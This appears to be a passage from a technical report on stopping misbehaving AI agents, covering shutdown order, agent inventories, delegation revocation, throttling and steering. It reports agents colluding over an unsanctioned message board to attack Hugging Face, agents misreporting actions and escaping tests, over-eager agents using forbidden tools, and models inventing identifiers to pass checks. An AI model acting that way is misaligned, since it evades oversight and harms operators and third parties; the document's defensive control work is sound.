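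How a sandbox ends determines how much evidence remains. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes*, deleting an OpenShell sandbox stops all its processes, releases its resources and purges the credentials that OpenShell supplied. If the agent's main process merely exits, OpenShell normally keeps the sandbox so that staff can read its logs and policy, but it will not run anything new there. The `--no-keep` option instead deletes the sandbox automatically when the agent's command exits. This is useful for cleaning up after automated software builds, but with this option set, an operator who ended the process of an agent under investigation would also delete its sandbox.

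A virtual machine is better for preserving evidence. In CrowdStrike's experiments, each harness runs in a dedicated virtual machine, never on a shared host, and staff can snapshot the machine, inspect it and restore it to an earlier state. They have to take the snapshot before restoring the machine, because restoring overwrites its current state. CrowdStrike says that none of its offensive agents has escaped its sandbox, but that is the company's account of its own tests. The invoice agent doesn't have its own virtual machine, so the company using it would have to isolate the agent's container or the whole host.

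### What CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can stop now

CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. According to CrowdStrike's release, an authorised administrator triggers the switch, and the product records each action in an audit trail.

At launch, a customer can have the gateway refuse an agent's traffic but should not count on the switch to end the agent's process. The release says that the switch is available immediately and lets a customer terminate an agent "where it runs", but DQ Channels describes termination on the endpoint, the machine where the agent runs, as the next planned step.

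In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools which only watch the network cannot stop an agent's actions, since the agent executes on the endpoint, and that they miss agents whose model runs on the same machine. The argument is sound, though CrowdStrike sells an endpoint sensor and is arguing against its rivals. It also applies to CrowdStrike's own switch until endpoint termination arrives, because an agent that is deleting files from its own disk may not need the gateway at all.

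The two releases also differ on whether the product blocks an agent from relaunching on the targeted host or host group, or "across the organization". Customers need to know which is right, because software that manages containers can restart an agent on a different host. They should also check which operating systems the product covers. In September, CrowdStrike said its sensor discovers agents on Windows and macOS, but a container like the invoice agent's would usually run on Linux.

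### Cutting the link to the model

NVIDIA's Sentry enforces isolation by running on separate hardware, a data processing unit that handles a server's network traffic independently of the main processor. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, this unit sits between the agent and its model, and Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security. An agent that took control of the host's operating system would still not control the unit.

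NVIDIA (2026) argues for controls that do not depend on the agent, noting that some agents that recently broke out of test environments also misreported their actions. The case for separate hardware is good, but it is harder to judge how well Sentry works. NVIDIA promises "millisecond-scale containment and quarantine", but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details about what that means. OpenShell runs on common processors, but Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

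On an ordinary server, the company could use a firewall rule to cut the invoice agent's link to its model. The rule should apply only to that agent's container, since the healthy agents may use the same provider. If the invoice agent has its own key for the model, the company can revoke that too.

The provider could also cut the link from its end. *Beyond Training* (2026) says a model platform should be able to limit the rate of access, suspend a customer or workspace, withdraw a version of a model, and shut down the whole platform. Only a suspension comes close to what the finance department needs, and it would stop every agent in the same workspace. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for throttling, suspension and termination, but its safeguards team applies them under its own criteria. An operator can ask a provider for help but should not rely on getting it within minutes.

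### The order of operations

Suppose someone begins by killing the invoice agent's container. Many companies run containers with Kubernetes, software that keeps a set number of copies of each program running. Kubernetes would start a replacement, and if the agent's identity still works, the replacement can get a new token and resume paying invoices. Killing the container also erases anything the first copy had only in memory, including the calls it was about to make, but leaves Friday's payment in the queue.

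A better sequence ends the process last.

| Step | What the operator does to the invoice agent | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new launches | Disables its identity, refuses new copies of its container, and turns off its schedules | Stopping the agent could otherwise start a replacement |
| 2. Fence effects | Refuses its payments at the gateway and holds its jobs on the second host | Work on other machines would continue after the container lost its connections |
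| 3. Cut connections | Cuts the container's link to the model, then its other links | The agent could otherwise keep acting while staff copied its state |
| 4. Save state | Pauses the container and copies its memory, files and logs | Ending the process would erase its memory |
| 5. End processes | Ends the harness and all its child processes | By now the operator has the evidence and has blocked a restart |

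In Kubernetes, the operator can block new launches with a rule that refuses new copies of the agent's container. This leaves the existing container running, whereas setting the number of copies to zero would end it before anyone has saved its state. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses similar rules to prevent agents from deleting workloads, reducing them to zero copies or modifying the control system. The kill switch must use an account that those restrictions do not cover. Many companies also keep their intended settings in a central repository, and software may automatically undo any change made only to the live system. The operator then has to change the repository too, or the agent may return a few minutes later.

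Stopping an agent can also start other work. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Companies often set up backups this way. If the second host starts its own payment run when it receives no signal from the invoice agent for five minutes, disconnecting or pausing the container would trigger that run, just as killing it would. The operator therefore has to disable the backup beforehand. Where a service must continue, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. For the company, that could be a clerk who pays urgent invoices by hand.

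The operator may not know about every such task, which is another reason to fence effects early. Khan's gate and Zhu and Wang's fence could both do this. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another design, in which the agent cannot call a payment service directly. A connector holds the credentials and must get a current allowance before each consequential action, and a retry needs a new decision. If the second host also paid through this connector, withdrawing the allowance would block both Friday's payment and the unexpected backup run.

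The design has gaps, but it requires the operator to identify many of them in advance. Every worker must either come under the connector's control or be marked as ungoverned, and the operator has to notify third parties separately. In an emergency, staff can use these exceptions to see which machines and companies they need to deal with themselves.

The controller must keep its own connection to the system when it cuts the agent's connections. A command to drop all traffic could prevent the controller from checking whether the command worked, saving the agent's state or ending its process. This is fairly simple to avoid for the invoice agent, because the controller can disconnect the container and still communicate with the container engine on the host. Isolating a whole host requires a separate management channel that the agent cannot use. NVIDIA offers one version for shared data centres,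 which runs management functions on the data processing unit, where tenants cannot access them. An operator using OpenShell must also keep the supervisor connected to the service that manages the sandboxes.

The isolation also has to survive a restart. Some firewall rules exist only in memory, so rebooting the host could remove them and reconnect the agent.

The operator should pause the container as soon as its connections are gone. Otherwise the harness might exit in response to the lost connections and lose the contents of its memory. The saved copy of that memory may contain access tokens and suppliers' bank details, so it needs protection too. Once the copy is safe, the operator can end the processes without much hurry.

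This order is meant for an agent that does its damage through other systems. If the invoice agent were deleting files on its own host, fencing payments and cutting its network would not help, and the operator should pause or end the process at once, even if some evidence is lost. For duplicate payments, the order adds little delay because an automated controller can send the commands for the first three steps within seconds.

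The step on the second host is the hardest to carry out precisely. The company wants to hold the invoice agent's jobs and let everyone else's continue. Lu warns that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work. If the queue does not show which agent created each job, the company has to hold the whole queue or let Friday's payment go through.

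## How does the switch know which systems to isolate?

The operator gives the kill switch an agent's name, but container engines, gateways and queues act on containers, tokens and jobs. It can be difficult to tell which of these belong to the agent, for example when a queue doesn't show who created each job. The shutdown controller looks them up in the agent-to-system map, which records the runtime systems, credentials and outstanding work that belong to each agent. If the map is wrong, the controller can carry out every command correctly and still leave the agent running.

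### Why an agent's identity does not show where it runs

The identity service holds one record for the invoice agent, which shows what the agent may do but not where it runs. At the end of the month, the company might run three copies, or instances, under that identity to clear a backlog. Stopping one would leave the other two paying invoices. The host's name isn't enough to identify what to isolate either, because the invoice agent shares its host with two healthy agents.

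An agent's location can also change. If a host fails, Kubernetes can start a replacement copy of the agent on another host, usually under a different name. The helper that checks suppliers' bank details may have started on another machine or at another company.

In some companies, several agents share one identity. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice, found that agents most commonly authenticate with static API keys, usernames and passwords, or shared service accounts. If the invoice agent and its two neighbours all sign in through one service account, the gateway can't distinguish them, so its log doesn't show which one made a payment. Revoking the account stops all three.

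### What the map has to contain

The Cloud Security Alliance says an inventory of agents should show basic facts, such as which agents exist, where they run, what systems they can access, what credentials they hold and who owns them. A kill switch also needs to distinguish between running copies of an agent, find the work those copies have handed off, and show how old its information is.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the invoice agent |
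|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its identifier in each system that uses one | One name in the identity service, another in the gateway, a label on the container |
| Instance | Each running copy | One copy, started on Monday morning |
| Runtime system | Where that copy executes, and its connections | A container on the first host, with links to the payment gateway and the model provider |
| Credentials | Tokens and keys, including any it has passed on | The 60-minute access token and a key for the model |
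| Outstanding work | Jobs, timers and sub-agents that could still act | Friday's payment, which the second host will run |
| Owner | The person who can approve a stop | The head of accounts payable |
| Last confirmed | When something last observed the agent there | 9.58 this morning |

The owner is easy to leave out of an entry, and finding out who it is during an emergency is hard. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey in which 28% of respondents said the security department was responsible for agents' access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. The time of last confirmation should come from an observation, such as a reply from the container engine. If it were only the time of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake would make old information look recently confirmed.

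Robert Saul manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents. In workshop slides, Saul (2026) advises companies to list a system's service accounts, keys and delegation tokens before an incident, and to work out what they can isolate without breaking production.

With such a map, the lookup from an agent to its targets is short:

1. Find every identifier that the company's systems use for the agent.
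2. List all the instances that run under those identifiers.
3. For each instance, list its runtime system, connections, credentials and outstanding work.
4. Check the list against the live systems, for example by asking the container engine whether the container is still there.
5. Send each target to whatever manages it.

### Three lookups for the invoice agent

Suppose the head of finance orders a stop at ten o'clock and the map is correct. The lookup returns the container on the first host, the access token, the model key and Friday's payment. The container engine confirms that the container is there. The controller then isolates the container and holds the one job on the second host. The two healthy agents are unaffected.

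Suppose that Kubernetes moved the invoice agent to a third host overnight, but the map still lists the first. The controller skips the live check and tells the first host to disconnect a container that is no longer there, so the container engine returns an error. A badly designed controller might treat every error as a reason to widen its target, and cut off the whole first host. That command would succeed, and both healthy agents would lose their connections. The invoice agent would keep running on the third host, while the dashboard would correctly show that the first host is isolated.

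Widening the target makes sense when an engine doesn't reply. But if the engine returns "no such container", the map is out of date, and the controller should search for the agent elsewhere. The stale entry would do less harm if the operator had first refused the agent's payments at the gateway, because the gateway identifies the agent by its token, wherever the container is.

Automation can select the wrong machines even when the records are accurate. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes an engineer at Google who tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack belonged to Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of content close to users. A bug made the query select every machine in the network, which slowed service and led to two days of manual cleanup. Perot and Schulman argue that it is easier to put safeguards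 in the automation than to fix everything that uses it.

For a kill switch, the equivalent safeguard is a limit on how many systems one order can isolate without a second person's approval. The limit can be fairly high because an isolated host, unlike an erased disk, can be reconnected, and a low limit would delay stopping an agent with forty copies.

In the last case, a developer put the invoice agent into service without registering it, so the lookup returns an empty list. The controller sends a command for each item on the list and reports success if no command fails. With an empty list, it sends no commands and reports success without isolating anything. This mistake is easy to make in code. For example, Python's built-in `all()` function, which checks whether every item in a list meets a condition, returns "true" for an empty list.

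Some identity software is designed to report success even when there was no valid token to revoke. Broadcom's support article *Revoke endpoint in OTK returns a HTTP 200 on invalid token* describes a gateway that returns the same success code for a real token and for one that never existed. Broadcom says this follows OAuth 2.0, the common standard for issuing and revoking access tokens. When the standard's developers discussed the rule on a mailing list, Lodderstedt (2013) preferred it as the simplest way to handle the error. Justin Richer agreed that it shouldn't matter to a program revoking a token whether the token was valid.

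Returning a success code for an unrecognized token is reasonable when a program is discarding its own token, which is useless afterwards either way. It is a poor rule for a kill switch, because an operator who submits the wrong token gets a success code while the invoice agent's real token still works. The controller should therefore report "no target found" as a failure, log it in the shutdown record, and alert someone to look for the agent by other means. It should return a different result when an agent has an up-to-date entry but no running instances, since there may be nothing to isolate.

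Checking for an empty list doesn't catch a partly complete map. If the company is running three copies and the map lists two, the controller can stop both and still leave a third of the agent's capacity in place. Zhu and Wang deal with incomplete answers by starting each shutdown with a fixed coverage manifest, a list of every place that has to account for the agent's authority. If any place on the list supplies no evidence, the result stays undetermined, however long the operator waits. The manifest depends on registration, so it would also miss a third copy on a machine that nobody registered.

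### Registration, sensors and entitlements

A company can build the map by making registration a condition of deployment. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes such a design for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. Each agent enters the registry as a draft before anyone evaluates it, and other software can find it there only after it passes its tests and receives approval. Registration is a good way to record an agent's purpose and owner, which are hard to discover later by watching the machine it runs on.

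Registration misses anything that nobody registered and anything that changed afterwards. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran in January, 82% said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting. The alliance's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents slightly overstates this result, because the respondents were reporting agents that had already been discovered. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Still, the result suggests that many organisations' registries are incomplete.

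Old registry entries also cause trouble. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. In the AgentCore design, the registry marks an agent as retired before the system takes down its runtime, so a kill switch that skipped retired agents could miss one that was still running.

Endpoint sensors inspect the machine directly, so nobody has to register anything. According to CrowdStrike (2026), its sensor keeps a live inventory of running and dormant agents, including those that staff installed without approval, and shows who deployed each one. A sensor could have detected the invoice agent's overnight move. But it can't detect agents on machines where it isn't installed, and CrowdStrike's discovery probably doesn't extend to the invoice agent's Linux container. A sensor on the first host also might not connect the agent with a payment waiting on the second, or with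 funds that an outside provider has reserved.

JetStream Security (2026) sells a kill switch that works from permissions. Its "AI Blueprints" map each agent's entitlements and trace its actions to a responsible owner. JetStream says the switch can revoke exactly the right access without affecting other agents, because each agent's authority comes from its own entitlements. Agents that share a service account have no separate entitlements to revoke, however, and shared accounts are among the most common arrangements in the Cloud Security Alliance's results. An entitlement map also doesn't necessarily show which host an agent is on, and it can miss an agent that is damaging files on its own disk with no special permission.

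A company can fix the shared accounts, though probably not during an incident. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends that IT teams inventory their agents, divide them into small local groups and give each agent workload its own identity.

The best map for the invoice agent would come from using all three methods and regularly comparing their results. If the registry lists the first host but the container engine shows the agent running on the third, someone can correct the entry before an emergency. If the gateway records calls from an agent that appears in no registry, someone can find out who runs it. Most companies do not yet have such a map. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on identity, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, and 32% relied on records that were not real-time.

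### Agents that get their authority from other agents

Even a perfect map of one agent doesn't show what to do about the other agents it has delegated work to. If a purchasing agent uses the same helper as the invoice agent, stopping the invoice agent and everything below it would also interrupt purchasing.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) works out which agents should stop by treating delegations as a graph. Each agent is a point, with an arrow, or edge, to every agent it has delegated authority to. A root is a source of authority that everyone already trusts, such as the finance department. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken route leads to it from a root.

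Call the graph G, and write reach(G) for the set of agents that such routes reach. If someone withdraws a delegation e, the agents that should stop are

reach(G) minus reach(G without e).

In other words, an agent should stop if it had authority before the withdrawal and has no route left afterwards.

One example in the paper has four agents, shown here with roles from the invoice example. The finance department authorises the invoice agent and the purchasing agent. Both delegate to the helper, which delegates to a search agent that looks up companies in public registers. The table compares the formula with a subtree stop, which halts the agent that the withdrawn edge points to and every agent below it.

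| Delegation withdrawn | Agents with a route afterwards | Agents that should stop | Agents a subtree stop would halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance department to invoice agent | Purchasing agent, helper, search agent | Invoice agent | Invoice agent, helper, search agent |
| Invoice agent to helper | All four | None | Helper, search agent |
| Both delegations to the helper | Invoice agent, purchasing agent | Helper, search agent | Helper, search agent |

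All four agents have a route at the start. When the finance department withdraws the invoice agent's authority, the helper and the search agent lose their routes through that agent but keep their routes through purchasing. Subtracting the three agents that still have a route from the original four leaves only the invoice agent to isolate. A subtree stop would also halt the helper and the search agent.

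A program can also stop too few agents when staff withdraw both of the helper's delegations. If it checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds each time that the helper still has the other route, so it stops nobody. In nearly 40,000 simulated cases, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. A program can avoid the error by removing both delegations from the graph before it calculates, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal. This matters in an incident, when staff may withdraw several delegations within a minute.

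A kill switch can also fail to stop an agent that belongs to another company. Suppose the search agent belongs to an outside firm and the invoice agent's delegation is the helper's only source of authority. Withdrawing that delegation should stop both the helper and the search agent, but a system that tracks only the company's own agents would stop only the helper. VERA therefore has each organisation sign its delegations and revocations, so that another organisation can check the result without querying a central service.

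Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan examined. In 13 of these combinations, an agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another valid source, VERA preserved the agent every time and a subtree stop halted it every time. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it shows little more than that the software works. It matters more how common shared agents are in practice. Liu, Yu and Jiang wrote the workflows themselves, but they also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 outside applications, and 31 of these graphs contained a step that more than one other step could lead to. This suggests that sharing is common but doesn't prove it, since two steps can lead to a third without each having its own authority to give.

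The calculation is fast enough for an emergency. With 2,000 agents, it took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures took about half a second. The calculation produces a list of agents, so the operator still needs the agent-to-system map to find their containers.

The formula also assumes that any one valid route is enough. If company policy requires both finance and purchasing to authorise the helper, losing either authorisation should stop it. If the invoice agent may have passed corrupted instructions to the helper, the operator should stop the helper regardless of who else has authorised it. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that revoking a whole agent can be right, for example when someone has stolen its key.

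If the helper keeps running, the system still has to handle the work it is doing for the invoice agent. Zhu and Wang require the system to record explicitly that the work has switched to an authority that is still valid, and to close any work that has no such authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal kill switch that invalidates every credential derived from the one the operator revokes, including those of sub-agents. This does not necessarily act as a subtree stop, because a helper with one credential from the invoice agent and another from purchasing keeps the second when the first is cancelled.

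Heartbeats offer some protection against sub-agents that nobody has mapped. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that stay valid only while a sub-agent keeps receiving proof that its parent is running. Once the parent stops, its sub-agents lose their authority within a set time. The same paper points out that delegation graphs such as VERA's are not built to follow an agent that rewrites or copies itself, or reverts to an earlier version. An operator who stops the current invoice agent may need to look for last month's version separately.

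### When a stop has to cover a group

A delegation graph contains only the relationships that someone recorded. The agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident formed relationships of their own.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work independently. A later investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

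Stopping one agent would have achieved little. The agent that created the board was running short of computing budget, so it handed its accumulated work to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to others. After that, the group no longer needed its founder. A map that correctly listed each agent with its own sandbox and credentials would have shown 1,200 unrelated entries. VERA's formula would have selected only the founder to stop, because nobody had formally delegated anything to the other agents.

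The operator would have had to choose how many agents to stop. Stopping only the 700 attackers would have left running about 500 agents that had used the same board and might have kept its files. Stopping all 1,200 would have required a complete record of which agents used the board, and an investigation may take days to produce one. Stopping the entire test requires no such record, and is by far the safest choice when the agents are only taking a test and no customer depends on them.

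OpenAI had an earlier chance to make that choice on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. They didn't know what would follow in July, but they had evidence that supposedly separate agents were communicating. That is a good reason to consider isolating the whole group, not just the agents named in the alert.

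*The Law of Stop* (2026) also concludes from the incident that an operator can interrupt the channel connecting a group of agents, which may be quicker than finding every member. However, agents can continue with the files and instructions they already have, so the operator should still stop the agents themselves. Homeland Security Newswire argues that organisations should practise stopping agents that are working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what several accomplish together.

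A group can form in an ordinary business without any agent breaking a rule. Lu notes that shared memory and saved instructions can affect other agents after the original run has ended, and that the operator may then have to stop work those agents have begun. For example, the invoice agent might write "invoice 1047 unpaid" in a shared file, and a healthy neighbouring agent might read it and send the supplier an apology with a new payment date. The invoice agent delegated nothing to its neighbour, so a delegation graph would not connect them.

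The map can record some of these connections in advance by listing which agents started from the same job and which read and write the same files, queues or message channels. Agents should not be grouped merely because they share a host, or every stop would also shut down the two healthy agents. The company also needs to name someone with the authority to stop each group, because the head of accounts payable may have no authority over the other agents that read the invoice agent's notes.

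## When is it better to slow an agent down than to cut it off?

An operator who knows where the invoice agent runs must still decide whether to throttle it or isolate it. Suppose the finance department knows that the agent has paid some invoices twice, but doesn't know why. The agent may have lost its list of completed payments, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in an invoice. Isolating the agent deals with both possibilities, but it also halts correct payments. Throttling lets those payments continue while someone investigates, but it also lets any attacker who controls the agent keep using it.

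### What isolation costs

Whoever is on call can order isolation without knowing what is wrong, and it is fairly easy to check. Once the container has no connections, none of its calls should reach the gateway, so a single call shows that something has failed. Throttling is harder to check because the agent's calls should still arrive, and staff have to work out which ones are harmless.

Cutting off one agent may also stop healthy ones. According to MuleSoft, the only way to stop an agent on most platforms is to tear down the runtime it shares with others. According to JetStream Security's *Stop One Agent. Not Your AI*, most enterprises run all their agents on one secret from the model provider, so withdrawing it stops every workflow that uses it. Both companies sell switches that stop one agent at a time, and "most" is their own estimate, but the Cloud Security Alliance's survey also found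 that shared accounts were common. An operator who expects a shutdown to take down healthy agents may well hesitate.

Isolation can also leave work half done. The invoice agent sends a payment and then marks the invoice as paid. If the operator cuts its connections between those two steps, the invoice still looks unpaid, and someone may pay it again by hand, as could happen after a cancelled run. TechTarget suggests rolling back the interrupted transaction, which works for a database entry but not for money that has left the account. A gentler method is to refuse the agent any new invoices and give it a few seconds to finish the current one. This is reasonable when the agent is merely faulty, but a bad idea if an attacker controls it.

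### How a rate limit works

The usual way to throttle an agent is with a token bucket. The gateway keeps a count of tokens, which rises at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each call uses one token, and the gateway refuses calls when none are left. These tokens are unrelated to the agent's access token. If the bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r a minute, the agent can make no more than B + r × t calls in t minutes.

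Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 calls a minute, and the operator gives it a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains two a minute. If the bucket starts full, the agent can make 11 calls in the first 30 seconds, using the 10 stored tokens and one that has just arrived. After that it can make one call every 30 seconds. In an hour it can make 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 calls, compared with 1,200 at full speed.

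The stored tokens normally let an agent handle a short burst without delay. In an emergency they could let ten more duplicate payments through, so the operator should start the bucket empty.

Payments need their own bucket, preferably one that counts the amount paid, since one large payment can do more damage than fifty small ones. If an agent makes 20 calls a minute, two of them payments, and a shared bucket allows only two calls, an attacker could use both for payments. The limit would then cut calls by 90% without reducing payments. All copies of an agent should draw on the same bucket, or three copies will get three times the limit.

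Throttling works best when the damage depends on the number of calls. Check Point's *How to Safely Utilize Agentic AI* describes an agent that keeps retrying a task it cannot finish and runs up charges for computing and outside services. Slowing that agent to a tenth of its speed would cut the charges to about a tenth over the same period. For unplanned spending, TechTarget recommends a slowdown or a limited circuit breaker rather than stopping the whole system.

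A rate limit can also hide a fault in the agent. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that a gateway can monitor an agent's call rate for sudden spikes. Once the gateway throttles the agent, the number of accepted calls no longer spikes, so the monitor should count refused calls as well.

### Measures in between

An operator can restrict what an agent does without slowing everything or stopping it altogether.

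| Measure | What the invoice agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Look up suppliers and read invoices | It can still collect bank details and send them wherever it has a connection |
| Blocking one tool | Everything except pay | Another tool may be able to make the same payment |
| Human approval for each action | Make the payments that a clerk approves | The clerk may approve without checking |
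| Pausing one session | Work on its other tasks | The fault may affect every session |
| Quarantining one instance | Keep working through its other copies | The other copies may have the same fault |

Narrower measures require a more precise diagnosis of the problem. MuleSoft lets operators stop a single request, a session, an instance or a tenant, meaning all of one customer's agents. Pausing a session is enough if one poisoned invoice caused the problem, but not if the agent has lost its list of completed payments.

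Human approval slows an agent to the speed of the person approving. A clerk who spends a minute checking each payment can approve at most 60 an hour. After approving ninety good payments in a row, the clerk is also likely to look less closely at the next one, and clicking "yes" can become a habit. Lasso Security, which sells security software for AI, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and blames approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of those requests may have been harmless.

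It helps to ask for approval less often. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent that processes approved invoices and comes across a subscription renewal. Conventional software would stop because the renewal is outside its rules, whereas an agent may infer that renewing supports its task and try to pay. OpenAI recommends letting routine invoices through and requiring independent approval for the new commitment. In an emergency, the finance department could likewise leave lookups alone, throttle small payments, send large ones to a clerk and block changes to suppliers' bank details.

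### A simple cost comparison

The following figures are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful, h the harm it does per minute at full speed, and f the fraction of that harm that remains under throttling. Isolation costs C_I a minute in lost work, including the work of any healthy agents it interrupts, and throttling costs C_T. If isolation ends the harm completely, the expected costs per minute are:

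- isolation: C_I
- throttling: C_T + p × f × h

Isolation is therefore cheaper when p × f × h exceeds C_I − C_T. If h is $1,000, f is 0.1, C_I is $50 and C_T is $10, then p × $100 has to exceed $40, so isolation is cheaper when p is above 0.4.

| Probability that the agent is harmful | Leave it alone | Throttle it | Isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10 | $11 | $50 |
| 0.2 | $200 | $30 | $50 |
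| 0.4 | $400 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.6 | $600 | $70 | $50 |

With these numbers, throttling becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of about 0.011, so even a faint suspicion justifies it, but isolation requires a probability close to one half.

The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Suppose C_I is $50 because the operator has to cut off the whole host, which gives a threshold of 0.4. If an accurate agent-to-system map lets the operator isolate only the container, at a cost of $20, the threshold falls to 0.1, and isolation becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of suspicion. A poor throttle also lowers the threshold. If C_I stays at $50 but the throttle lets through half the harm instead of a tenth, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.08.

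Other changes favour throttling. If restarting the agent and repairing half-done work costs $600, that adds $20 a minute to the cost of a 30-minute isolation and raises the threshold to 0.6. Isolation may also fail to end the harm, for example because the second host keeps making payments. If 5% of the harm continues, isolation prevents only half of the harm that throttling would let through, and the threshold rises to 0.8. In that case it is better to fence the second host's payments, since leaving the agent connected would not stop them either.

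### When one action does all the damage

The comparison doesn't hold when harm comes all at once instead of building up minute by minute. Suppose a harmful invoice agent would make one fraudulent payment of $500,000 in the next half hour, whether or not the operator throttles it. Isolating the agent for that half hour costs 30 × $40 = $1,200 more than throttling it. Isolation is then worth the money if p is above 1,200 / 500,000 = 0.0024, or roughly one chance in 400, compared with the earlier threshold of 0.4.

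Deleting the only copy of a file or publishing customers' records can't be undone. An operator who knows which actions are irreversible can block those and throttle the rest. If the agent has broad access and nobody can list the irreversible things it might do, isolating it is safer.

The value of p is also a guess, and staff who dread an interruption can easily convince themselves that it is low. The formula is more useful before an incident, when the company can work out which agents it could throttle and which it should isolate at the first serious sign of trouble.

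### Steering the agent back to its task

According to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, the cybersecurity company Check Point argues that an operator should usually redirect a misbehaving agent and keep the kill switch as a last resort. Check Point considers over-eager agents a much more common problem than hijacked ones. When an over-eager agent meets an obstacle, it may delete a file or use a forbidden tool to finish its job. Shutting it down also ends its useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration or a customer's request. Check Point warns that people will look for ways around security controls that interrupt work too readily.

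Its alternative, agentic steering, compares each action the agent plans with its original task. The control lets safe actions through, and when it blocks a dangerous one, it tries to offer the agent a safe alternative. For instance, when the invoice agent tries to pay invoice 1047 again, the control could block the payment and tell the agent to mark the invoice as paid and move on to the next one.

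In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security control. ETN gives no figures and doesn't describe the agents, tasks or attacks, and it notes that this was a research test, not a measurement of a commercial product. The result is a reason to try steering agents this way, but it is weak evidence for choosing steering over a stop.

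*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the idea. It describes a system that tracks how data moves through an agent's work and checks it against written policies. When the agent breaks a policy, the system returns feedback specific to that policy and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence.

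Other results are less encouraging. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents corrected a refused call more often when they learned which rule it had broken, but this feedback did not significantly change how often they completed their tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small models on airline and retail customer service. Its controls intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The models often made up user identifiers to get past a required identity check. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 guardrails to a coding agent, and in 55 of 300 runs the agent missed some harmless work that it could still have done.

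So whether steering works seems to depend heavily on how well the particular model recovers from a refusal. The company can test this in advance by refusing some of the invoice agent's payments in a copy of the system that handles no real money.

### Why a hijacked agent is different

Steering depends on the agent still trying to do the task the operator gave it. If an attacker has replaced that task, offering the agent a safe way to complete the original one won't help. Check Point accepts this and recommends stopping a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people cannot react as fast as the agent acts.

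In Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026), David Cottingham of Airlock Digital, which sells a steering product, argues that clear boundaries let trusted agents adapt when something blocks an action. His argument covers only trusted agents. A hijacked agent would use explanations of why an action was blocked to look for another route. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* distinguishes a guardrail, which blocks one action, from a kill switch, which controls the agent itself.

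The finance department cannot tell from the duplicate payments which kind of agent it has. The agent's response to steering is some evidence. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) returns a blocked action with feedback so that the agent can propose another, and ends the run if the agent uses up a set budget without an acceptable proposal. The company could similarly isolate the invoice agent after three attempts to repeat a refused payment. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since a hijacked agent may accept two suggestions and wait for a better opportunity. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, therefore recommends a hard policy at the tool gateway for cases where steering isn't enough.

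### Automatic and human triggers

The invoice agent can make 100 calls in the five minutes someone might take to read an alert and decide what to do. Few companies let software decide instead. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey of 418 professionals, 11% said their company automatically blocks an agent that steps outside its job, 38% said it waits for a person's approval, and 24% said it only logs the event, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

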